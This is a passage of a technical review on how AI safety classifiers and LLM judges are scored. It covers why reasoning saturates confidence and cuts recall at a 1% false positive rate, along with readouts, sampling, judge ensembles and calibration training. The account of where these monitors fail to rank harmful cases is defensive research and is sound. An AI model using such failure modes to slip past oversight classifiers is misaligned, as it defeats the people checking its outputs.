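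Confidence scores probably saturate because the verdict repeats the conclusion of the text before it. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 outputs for each prompt in a set taken from OpenAI Moderation. In 94.6% to 99.8% of outputs, depending on the model, the model assigned the verdict a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was correct.

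Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the reasoning about one prompt with reasoning about a different prompt that had led to the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new verdict was again almost certain. The probability therefore depended much more on what the text concluded than on the prompt. Small differences between scores near 1 may then reflect how plainly a text states its conclusion, which may have little to do with how harmful the case is. The study did not test this possibility, because it measured calibration and not recall at a low FPR.

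### Confident errors, ties and the order of flagged cases

Polarization alone does not reorder cases, so the loss of recall must come from ties or from harmless cases that score higher than harmful ones. The fine-tuned classifier's AUROC also fell from 0.884 to 0.855 when reasoning was switched on, which polarization alone could not have caused.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to heavier tails. They plotted QwQ-32B's scores as log(p/(1 − p)), and more harmless cases had extremely high values with reasoning on. On OpenAI Moderation, recall at 1% FPR dropped from 27.0% to 1.9%. Heavier tails raise the threshold, but recall falls only if the scores of harmful cases rise less than the threshold does. The plots suggest that rounding was not the main problem for this model, since a probability stored as exactly 1 has no finite value on this scale.

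On the four sets of prompts, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning had two to five times the recall that random order would give (see the random-order column in the table). Its high scores still carried some information about harm, although less than its scores without reasoning. On four of the five sets of responses, its recall was about the same as random order would give, or lower, so a higher score was of almost no use for finding the harmful responses among those it flagged.

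The strangest result is on XSTest, where the published percentages correspond to 78 harmful and 368 harmless responses. With reasoning, the classifier flagged 76 of the harmful responses and 66 of the harmless ones at its default threshold. Limiting false alarms to 5% of harmless responses allows 18. If the flagged responses were ranked at random, a threshold set at that limit would catch about 21 harmful ones, but the actual threshold caught two. Either the most confident verdicts were disproportionately wrong, or many responses tied at the same score and including them would have exceeded the limit. The number of distinct scores would help to decide between these explanations, but the published results do not include it.

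The effect also depends on how many false alarms remain after reasoning. When few remain, how the model ranks them matters much less. On CovidQA, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning caught 92.0% of unsupported answers and flagged 2.4% of supported ones, or 12 out of 500. A 1% limit allows five false alarms. Even if the flagged answers had been ranked at random, the model would have caught 38% of unsupported answers (92.0% × 5/12) within that limit, more than the 26.6% it caught without reasoning.

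Reasoning can greatly improve accuracy while adding little recall at a low false positive rate (FPR). On FinanceBench, it raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%, but the model still flagged 12.4% of supported answers by default, and recall at 1% FPR rose only from 10.2% to 15.8%. At 3% FPR, which is closer to the default rate, recall rose from 15.6% to 41.2%. On PubMedQA, the default FPR with reasoning was 27.6%, and recall at 1% FPR fell from 54.0% to 23.6%.

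Averaged over all the hallucination datasets, QwQ-32B had higher recall without reasoning at a 1% FPR (51.8% against 39.2%), about the same recall in both modes at 3%, and slightly higher recall with reasoning at 5%. On the safety datasets, its recall at 5% was still much lower with reasoning (40.2% against 59.1%). An operator considering a reasoning classifier can therefore start by checking its FPR at the default threshold. If that FPR is many times the operator's limit, the operator is relying on how the classifier ranks its most confident verdicts, and the results above give little reason to trust that ranking.

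### Token-probability scores and stated scores

The team also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence in its label on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared this stated score with the token-probability score from the same prompt. The table gives recall at 1% FPR.

| Dataset | Without reasoning, token probability | Without reasoning, stated score | With reasoning, token probability | With reasoning, stated score |
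|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompts* | | | | |
| ToxicChat | 46.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| WildGuard | 54.1% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Aegis | 39.7% | 4.7% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 29.0% |
| *Responses* | | | | |
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 21.1% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
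| XSTest | 94.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 42.3% |
| Average of all nine | 30.6% | 10.0% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Chegini and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are much better than stated scores, both with and without reasoning. The results without reasoning clearly support this, since stated scores had zero recall on five of the nine datasets. But with reasoning, the averages differ by only 1.3 percentage points, and stated scores were better on three datasets, most clearly on OpenAI Moderation.

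The two kinds of score ranked cases similarly. Their Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size, averaged 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. The team suggests that stated scores still failed because they take too few values to allow a finely tuned threshold.

Two tools' scores can be highly correlated even when one tool catches no harmful cases at a 1% limit on the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose one tool gives each of 1,000 cases a different score, and half the cases are harmful. A second tool keeps the same order but sorts the cases into ten groups of 100, with one score per group. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.995. If the second tool's top group contains 94 harmful cases and six harmless ones, its lowest non-zero FPR is 6/500, or 1.2%, so its recall at a 1% limit is zero. The correlation stays high because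 it depends on all 1,000 cases, and only a few near the top determine the threshold.

The XSTest figures without reasoning fit this explanation well. At 1% FPR, the token-probability score caught 94.9% of harmful responses, so the model could rank most of them above the harmless ones, yet the stated score caught none. With 368 harmless responses, the limit allows three false alarms, so if four harmless responses had the top stated score, no threshold could flag anything and stay within the limit. This is probably the study's clearest sign that ties reduce detection, although only the raw scores could confirm it.

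The wording of the prompt mattered too. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall from token probabilities was 8.1% under the standard prompt and 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a confidence score. Without reasoning, the same change in prompt moved the average only from 31.7% to 30.6%. The top of the ranking seems less stable when the model reasons.

In a test of label formats on Qwen2.5-32B, recall on BeaverTails was also higher without reasoning in every format. With reasoning, recall was 8.9% for the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe", 19.7% when both were in capitals and 18.0% when both were in lower case. Without reasoning, it stayed between 29% and 30.4%.

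### Averaging the modes and asking for certainty

The simplest remedy is to average each case's scores from the two modes. On the hallucination datasets, this raised QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% FPR to 58.0%, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. Recall on CovidQA reached 79.2%. Accuracy was about as high as with reasoning alone. The DeepSeek model's average recall also rose, from 51.3% without reasoning to 55.9%.

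Averaging probably works because the two scores affect the result differently. When the score with reasoning is close to 0 or 1, it mostly determines whether a case lands in the upper or lower half of the scale, and the direct score orders the cases within each half. For example, two cases that both score 0.999 after reasoning, but have direct scores of 0.7 and 0.4, average 0.85 and 0.70, which makes them much easier to separate with a threshold. A harmless case with a direct score of 0.9 that reasoning reduces to 0.001 averages 0.45, below both.

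But averaging also lowers the score of a harmful case that reasoning wrongly clears, which may be why it helped less with safety classification. Across the five general-purpose models, averaging changed recall at 1% FPR by −3.1 to +1.3 percentage points compared with no reasoning, lowering it for two. The team's claim that averaging consistently matches or beats the better mode holds for QwQ-32B on hallucinations, but not for every model and dataset.

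Another remedy was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning and a required certainty of 90%, recall at 1% FPR on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. A stricter threshold could not have changed recall at a fixed FPR, so the instruction must have changed how the prompts were ranked, perhaps because the reasoning less often led the models to judge a harmless prompt unsafe. The instruction had smaller effects without reasoning, but the models still performed better overall in that mode.

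Telling Llama 3 8B to list arguments for both labels before deciding helped only a little. On Aegis, recall at 1% FPR rose from 15.9% with ordinary reasoning to 21.1% or 21.5%, depending on which label's arguments came first. Recall without reasoning was 44.0%, so one-sided arguments explain only a small part of the gap.

### Tests from 2026

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) addressed the fine-tuned classifier's mismatch between training and use by training two copies of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. One learned to reason before giving a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were 81.35% and 81.42%, respectively. This suggests that reasoning adds little accuracy over a model trained to answer without it, at least for a small model on standard benchmarks.

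Na did not publish recall at a strict threshold for that pair. At 1% FPR, Na compared a reasoning guard model, which caught 10.1% of harmful cases, with LeanGuard, a much smaller classifier without reasoning, which caught 44.8%. The gap resembles the one Chegini and colleagues found, but the two models also differ in architecture and original training. Na attributes the gap to polarized confidence, but polarized scores would explain the gap only if they were also tied or ranked cases less accurately.

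Na also argues that the reasoning model's verdict is fixed before it writes anything. A probe of its activations estimated the probability of harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. This is compatible with the steep rise that Chegini and colleagues measured. They followed only false positives, while an average over many inputs can stay flat as some scores rise and others fall.

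Sampling the reasoning again and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs, which is better evidence for Na's view. But that is still a large share for an operator with a 1% FPR limit. If verdicts on harmless inputs change as often, chance variation in a single reasoning text could account for more false alarms than the limit allows.

Models that answer questions about images show a related effect. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested whether models are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B was often more accurate, but the probabilities of its answer tokens were worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Three other models showed the same trend, and the effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average,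 so length alone does not explain the overconfidence. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority remained a reliable guide to correctness, which fits the earlier argument that a single reasoning text does not show the variation between texts.

Saturation also occurs in larger models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that the final-answer probabilities of reasoning models can be heavily saturated after long reasoning. The researchers therefore measured the confidence of Gemini 3 Flash and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 95% of the way through their reasoning on two question sets.

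These 2026 studies support the finding that reasoning makes verdicts overconfident, and Welch and colleagues also found that it worsened ranking. None of them compares recall at 1% FPR with and without reasoning in the same safety classifier, so estimates of how much recall is lost at a strict threshold still come from the older models that Chegini and colleagues tested.

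## Experiments on how the score is read out

An operator can often get finer scores from a model without retraining it. A language model that grades a case from 1 to 10 computes a probability for every grade before it writes its answer, and a tool that records only the written grade discards these probabilities. In the table, p_k is the probability of grade k, rescaled so that the probabilities for all grades add up to 1.

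| Readout | Score | Access needed | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade | The k with the largest p_k | Text | One run |
| Mean grade | Σ k × p_k | Token probabilities | One run |
| Verdict-word probability | p(unsafe) / [p(unsafe) + p(safe)] | Token probabilities | One run |
| Verdict-word logit | log p(unsafe) − log p(safe) | Log-probabilities | One run |
| Average of n sampled runs | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Text | n runs |
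| Several judges | Weighted average of their scores or distributions | Text or token probabilities from each | One run of each judge |

Suppose a monitor grades two cases, and 10 is the most likely grade for both. For case A, it puts 90% of the probability on 10 and 10% on 9, so the mean is 9.9. For case B, it puts 55% on 10 and 45% on 7, so the mean is 8.65. A threshold of 9 on the mean flags only case A, while the same threshold on the most likely grade flags both. Experiments are needed to test whether cases like A are more harmful than cases like B.

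### The mean grade against the most likely grade

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two readouts, the mean grade and the most likely grade, on pairs of responses in which people had identified the better one. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and 1,132 from MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Four language models from 2024 or earlier acted as judges. A judge earned one point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. Across all models, datasets and prompts, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

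The gains were clearest when the judge graded each response separately, as most oversight tools do. The table gives the judge's accuracy on RewardBench when it graded on a scale of 1 to 9.

| Judge | Most likely grade, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Most likely grade, without | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
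| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Breaking ties accounts for almost all of the improvement. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those. Raising accuracy on the tied pairs from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy, close to the actual gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.1.

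The gains were smaller on RewardBench's safety questions. Without reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points, depending on the judge. With reasoning, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.0. Most of the average improvement for GPT-4o and Llama came from maths and coding questions, so the average probably overstates what a safety tool would gain.

Written reasoning narrows the distribution of grades, so the mean captures less information beyond the most likely grade. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution averaged 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.31 with it. Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the mean was used as the score, but only 1.4 points when the most likely grade was used. The smaller models still needed reasoning when the prompt asked them to pick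 the better of two responses instead of grading them.

A longer scale was not a substitute for taking the mean. When the scale went from 9 to 99 points, the accuracy of GPT-4o's mean fell from 88.0% to 86.7% and Llama's stayed at 79.3%. On the longer scale, GPT-4o concentrated its probability on round numbers. With reasoning, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 3.6% each on MT-Bench, and the numbers next to them 0.2%.

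The mean treats uncertainty above and below it alike. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried subtracting a penalty for probability on low grades, which raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. For a monitor that grades suspicion, the equivalent would be a bonus for probability on high grades, which would score a case split evenly between 6 and 10 higher than one graded 8 with certainty.

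### TrustJudge and conflicts between scores and comparisons

*TrustJudge* also uses the mean, but asks for grades on a 100-point scale and converts the result to a 5-point one. A judge's grades conflict with its own direct comparison of two responses if the response with the higher grade does not win, or if the grades tie and one response wins. Compared with ordinary 5-point grades, *TrustJudge* reduced these conflicts from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

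Those reductions in conflicts are weaker evidence than the accuracy gains above, because even random tiebreaks would remove about half of the conflicts in which the grades tie and the comparison has a winner. Random tiebreaks would not raise accuracy on average, since the accuracy test already gives half a point for a tie.

For GPT-4o, taking the mean on the 5-point scale reduced conflicts to 25.5%, and the longer scale alone reduced them to 24.0%. In the other study, though, the longer scale slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so an operator should test the scale instead of assuming that a longer one is better.

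A better readout did not make up for a judge's poor grades. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason, had conflicts in 58.8% of pairs with ordinary grades and in 49.3% with *TrustJudge*, compared with 29.7% and 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The *TrustJudge* team suggests that training on maths damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge, but did not test this.

The method's printed formula needs checking before use, because it takes the exponential of each probability, although the accompanying text describes logits. As printed, it would give a mean score of 51.3 when all the probability is on grade 100, and 49.7 when it is all on grade 1. Dividing each grade's probability by the sum over all grades avoids this problem.

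### Probabilities and logits of verdict words

If a tool records only a judge's "yes" or "no", it has only one useful threshold. Gulati and Wunder had three open models judge their own maths answers and compared the written verdict with the probability of the verdict word. Across two datasets, the written verdict had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.70 for telling correct answers from errors, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the probability from the same run.

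The tool has to find every token that expresses the verdict. A loose search for words beginning with "no" matches 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". The extra matches hardly mattered in this case, since loose and exact matching gave AUROCs within about 0.001 of each other for every model.

Labels made of several tokens cause more trouble. Some models write 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, so a tool that reads only the first token would mistake a 10 for a 1. Scoring the whole string avoids that error but can introduce another. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, tested this on logic puzzles with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". When they scored only the label's first token, Qwen3.5-9B chose the right answer 57% of the time. When they also counted the probability of the rest of the string, including a closing tag, accuracy fell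 to 33%, the level expected from guessing.

The scores still contained information about the answers. On puzzles with unfamiliar wording, the model answered "unknown" in 999 of 1,000 cases. Yan and colleagues added one constant to all scores for "true" and another to all scores for "false", choosing constants that made the three answers about equally common on a separate set of unlabelled puzzles. Accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. A safety classifier that gives the same verdict on every case may therefore still rank cases usefully. But with only two verdict words, adding such constants just moves the default threshold, as contextual calibration does.

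### When an interface returns only the top 20 tokens

Many commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder simulated this limit and divided the verdict words' probabilities by the sum of those that remained. AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 for every model and dataset. At most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither verdict word in the top 20, and those received a score of 0.5.

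Such a small change in AUROC is reassuring about the overall ranking, but there could still be a problem at a strict threshold. If "unsafe" is among the top 20 tokens and "safe" is not, the rescaled score is exactly 1, whatever the probability of "safe" was. This happens to the most confident verdicts, where an operator with a 1% FPR limit needs the scores to differ. Ranking these cases by the original log-probability of "unsafe" would separate some of them, but that number also falls when the model assigns probability to irrelevant words.

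The limit affects long grading scales more directly. *TrustJudge* also collected only the top 20 log-probabilities, which cannot cover all 100 grades. If the missing grades hold 2% of the probability, the calculated mean can be wrong by up to 0.02 × 99, or about 2 points. This error is small on a 100-point scale, but it could easily reverse the order of two cases with means of 97 and 98. A scale of 1 to 9 fits within the limit unless other words fill the list.

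### A trained readout for comparison

Gulati and Wunder also trained a probe on the model's activations from just before it gave its verdict. The language model stayed the same, but the probe needed thousands of labelled answers, so the experiment tests how much information the verdict probability leaves out. When reviewers checked 5% of answers, the probe found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the verdict probability did.

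The smallest gains look more impressive after accounting for the error rate. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, reviewing 5% of them all can find at most a fifth of the errors. The table therefore converts the published figures into the share of reviewed answers that were wrong.

| Model and dataset | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among those reviewed, verdict probability | Wrong among those reviewed, probe |
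|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 32% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 50% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 43% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 85% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 79% | over 99% |

Ties at the cutoff were too small to explain these differences, so the probe must have ranked the most suspicious answers better, but only on the kind of data it had been trained on. When the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and it did worse than the verdict probability in five of six cases. The datasets also differed in numerical precision and the length limit for answers, so the change of questions may not be the only cause of the drop. An operator who has no labeled data from the intended use is safer using the verdict probability.

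### The limits of repeated sampling

When an interface returns only text, the operator can run the model several times and average the results. Five yes-or-no runs give only six possible scores, from zero yeses to five. A harmless case with a 90% chance of a "yes" in each run gets the top score with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Suppose 2% of harmless cases have a 90% chance of a "yes" on each run and the rest never get one. After five runs, about 1.2% of harmless cases would get the top score, so no threshold would meet a 1% FPR limit. Seven runs would lower the figure to 0.96%, only just under the limit. If every harmful case has a 99% chance of a "yes" on each run, a threshold of seven out of seven would catch 93% of them, but every case would need seven runs.

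Without written reasoning, a single run gives a verdict-word probability of 0.90 for the harmless case and 0.99 for the harmful one. Sampling estimates the same numbers less precisely. Repeated runs are more useful when the model writes out its reasoning, because the score then depends on which reasoning it happens to write.

An operator with access to probabilities can combine the two methods by averaging the verdict probability over several reasoned runs. Suppose half of a model's texts about a case give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.5. The expected average is 0.7 whether the operator averages yes-or-no verdicts or probabilities, but the variance of a single verdict is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while that of a single probability is only 0.04. Five probabilities are therefore as informative as about 26 verdicts. If the probabilities are saturated at 0.99 or 0.01 instead, as in the earlier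 example, the variances are 0.21 and 0.20, so averaging probabilities is barely more efficient than averaging verdicts.

Wang, Zhang and Choi used one reasoning text per response, so their results don't cover this method. In a related test, they had a judge compare two responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the most likely verdict from each run, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before choosing a verdict. If a judge narrowly prefers one response in the first run and strongly prefers the other in the second, combining the verdicts produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities does not.

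### Combining several judges

Different models make different mistakes, so averaging their scores might help more than running one model repeatedly. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combined six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models graded summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translations and helpfulness on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, which gave ten test settings. The team compared the results with human grades using Spearman correlation.

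Their method combines the judges' whole grade distributions before taking a mean. The combined probability of grade k is proportional to

exp[(1/T) × Σ w_j log p_jk],

where p_jk is the probability that judge j gives to grade k, w_j is that judge's weight and T is a temperature. A small network sets the weights separately for each case. The judges need no retraining, but the network learns from human grades.

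With equal weights, the six judges had an average correlation of 0.304, lower than the 0.341 from using the best single judge in each setting. Learned weights raised it to 0.383, but the improvement over the best single judge was within the margin of error on these ten settings. After the team added six more settings, the average gain was 0.039, with improvements in 12 of the 16. Adding judges therefore does not always help, and an operator needs labelled cases to choose or weight them.

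One reason is that the judges made similar mistakes. If their errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of the mean of m judges is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 among the six judges. By this formula, averaging all six reduces the error variance by only 19%, and an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would reduce it by 22%. Three selected judges had a correlation of 0.71, which gives a 20% reduction at half the cost. The formula also applies to repeated runs of one model, since averaging doesn't remove the mistakes those runs share either.

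Another risk of this kind of combination is that one judge with a saturated score can outweigh the others. With two verdict words, equal weights and a temperature of 1, the formula averages the judges' logits. Suppose two judges give "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.0001. The average probability is 0.60, but averaging the logits gives 0.17. In the team's translation tests on the 5-point scale, an equal-weight combination had a correlation of 0.002, while the best single judge had 0.141. Keeping two judges and retraining the weights gave 0.165.

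Operators without full access to probabilities can still get much of the benefit. The average correlation was 0.263 when the network that set the weights received only each judge's most likely grade, 0.310 with mean grades instead, 0.367 with both, and 0.378 with further summaries of the distributions, such as their spread. The full distributions added little beyond that.

### From agreement with people to recall at 1% FPR

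Most of these experiments measure agreement with human preferences or grades over the whole scale. Only the review test by Gulati and Wunder focuses on the most suspicious cases, and it fixes the number of reviews instead of the FPR, so the FPR can differ between scores. With Gemma on GSM8K and a 5% review budget, for instance, the verdict probability flagged 3.6% of correct answers and the probe flagged 2.2%.

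The arithmetic of ties applies directly to safety tools. Chegini and colleagues' comparison also suggests that how the score is read out matters at a 1% false positive rate. When QwQ-32B was run without reasoning, its token-probability score had about three times the average recall of its stated score.

How much a mean grade helps is much less certain. In the 10,000-case example, random flagging within the tie caught 40 of the 100 harmful cases at 1% FPR. Suppose the mean ranked harmful cases above harmless ones within that tie 72% of the time, the same rate as for GPT-4o's tied responses. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, flagging by the mean would catch about 54. At 0.1% FPR, it would catch about 15, compared with 4 for random flagging. But the 72% comes from pairs of responses to the same prompt, at every level of the scale. Harmful and harmless cases that both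 get a 10 may be much harder to tell apart.

A direct test would run one model on one set of labelled cases and store its complete grade distributions, verdict logits and repeated outputs. Researchers could then calculate every readout from the same runs, set each threshold on separate harmless cases, and compare recall at 1% FPR using a stated rule for ties. With 10,000 harmless test cases, about 100 would lie above the threshold, and with 1,000 harmful ones, the standard error of recall would be at most 1.6 percentage points. The comparison should hold compute constant, since five short runs may use less than one long run of reasoning.

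## Experiments on training for graded scores

Training can teach a model new distinctions, whereas a better readout can recover only those the model already makes. But several training methods that prevent overconfidence make scores look more moderate without improving how cases are ranked, and label smoothing can make the ranking worse.

### Label smoothing and logit normalisation

Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme targets. With K classes and a smoothing strength of α, the correct class gets a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. With two classes and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. For a target of 0.9, log loss is lowest at a logit of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, so training no longer pushes logits towards infinity.

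A model that learned these targets perfectly would give a case with a true probability of p a score of (1 − α)p + α/2, which rises with p, so cases would stay in the same order. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that real models behave differently. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and a model that labels the pixels of street scenes, changing only α between runs, and rejected each model's least confident predictions. Smoothing sometimes improved overall accuracy, but it consistently made confidence worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. The smoothed ImageNet models had to reject almost every image to get the error rate on accepted images down to 1%.

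The damage was greater on unfamiliar data. The team mixed ImageNet photos with sketches of the same kinds of object and kept the 10% classified with the highest confidence, or 9,088 images. Ordinary training produced 168 errors among these images, α = 0.1 produced 470, and α = 0.3 produced 905. Most of the additional errors were on sketches.

Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses. For the largest logit, the difference is

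α(1 − P_error) − α/K,

where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. A positive value means that smoothing pushes the logit down. Suppose α = 0.1, K = 1,000 and two predictions have the same confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 40%. The values are 0.095 and 0.040, so smoothing pushes the more reliable prediction down more than twice as hard. Wrong predictions end up with too much confidence relative to correct ones.

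The formula also applies when there are only two verdicts (K = 2). A prediction that is right only 40% of the time then gets a value of −0.01, so smoothing pushes its logit up. Among the cases a safety classifier confidently labels unsafe, the errors are false alarms, and raising their scores relative to those of the correct labels would lower recall at a strict threshold. However, the main experiments used image models, not oversight tools, and measured the error rate among accepted predictions instead of recall at a fixed false positive rate.

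Logit normalisation, applied after training, can repair much of the damage. It subtracts the mean from a case's logits, divides them by their p-norm, (Σ|vₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and uses the largest result as the confidence score. The developer chooses p on validation data. For example, logits of (3, −1, −1, −1) and (4, 1.04, −2.52, −2.52) both give the top label a probability of 0.948. With p = 2, their normalised scores are 0.87 and 0.73, so the case with the larger top logit ranks lower. This helps smoothed models because, at the same probability, their wrong predictions tend to have larger top logits than their correct ones. In models trained without smoothing, the top logit added little information about which predictions were wrong, and normalisation made little difference.

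The fix does not work for a classifier with only two logits. Subtracting the mean leaves logits of d and −d, and the normalised score is then 2^(−1/p) whatever the value of d, so every case with the same verdict would tie.

### Soft labels from annotator disagreement

Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every case, while a soft label reflects how annotators divided on each one. If seven out of ten call a case harmful, the target is 0.7. If all ten call it harmful, the target is still 1, and the logit can grow without limit.

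Annotators often disagree on safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on BeaverTails and found that each pair gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on the full range of judgments naturally improves calibration and reduces overfitting. Two later studies tested how much of the benefit depends on the annotators.

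In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgments of whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.49 when the model was trained on majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of label smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the annotators' on average, but neither smoothing nor temperature scaling taught the model which cases were ambiguous.

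The full gain requires many annotators. Three per item gave 51% of the improvement in the correlation, ten gave 74% and twenty gave 89%. In an exploratory test on DICES-990, a set of conversations rated for safety, the correlation rose from 0.44 with majority labels to 0.65 with three annotators and 0.77 with 58. The higher correlation means that the model gave middling scores to more of the contested cases, but it does not establish that harmful cases scored higher than harmless ones near the top of the scale.

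*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared training on soft labels with correcting a finished model. Five annotators rated 9,553 cyberbullying comments as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The table gives the Brier score, which is lower when the model's probabilities are closer to the share of annotators who chose each rating. The last column gives the score after adding a 12-parameter correction fitted to those shares.

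| Training target | As trained | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Label smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Soft labels look far better before temperature scaling, but only slightly better after it. Temperature scaling alone, fitted to majority labels, lowered the first model's score from 0.294 to 0.182. Soft labels brought no clear gain on severe comments, which are the most important to catch with a strict threshold. After temperature scaling, the model trained on majority labels had the lower Brier score on these comments in six of ten test splits.

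Disagreement between existing guard models is a cheaper source of graded labels. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combines the verdicts of three guard models into five safety levels, with unanimous verdicts at the two ends and three levels of disagreement between them. This adds gradations without human annotators, but an example that all three models misjudge in the same way still gets an extreme label.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

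Soft labels change the target, while a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score changes the penalty so that stating the true probability is the best strategy. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected Brier penalty for stating q is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this penalty into reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), makes a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. The reward is

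c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer that is right with probability p, the best confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss would not work as well for open questions, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, while an answer given with an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. This loophole disappears when the only possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe". If one verdict is right with probability p, the other is right with probability 1 − p, so the expected log penalty for honest confidence is the same for both.

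Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many answers uncertain. In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the answers are correct.

| Training and confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
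|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward, stated confidence | 37% | 0.50 | 46% | 0.50 |
| 0/1 reward, answer-token probability | 36% | 0.72 | 42% | 0.60 |
| 0/1 reward, separate classifier | 7% | 0.66 | 24% | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 3% | 0.69 | 21% | 0.68 |

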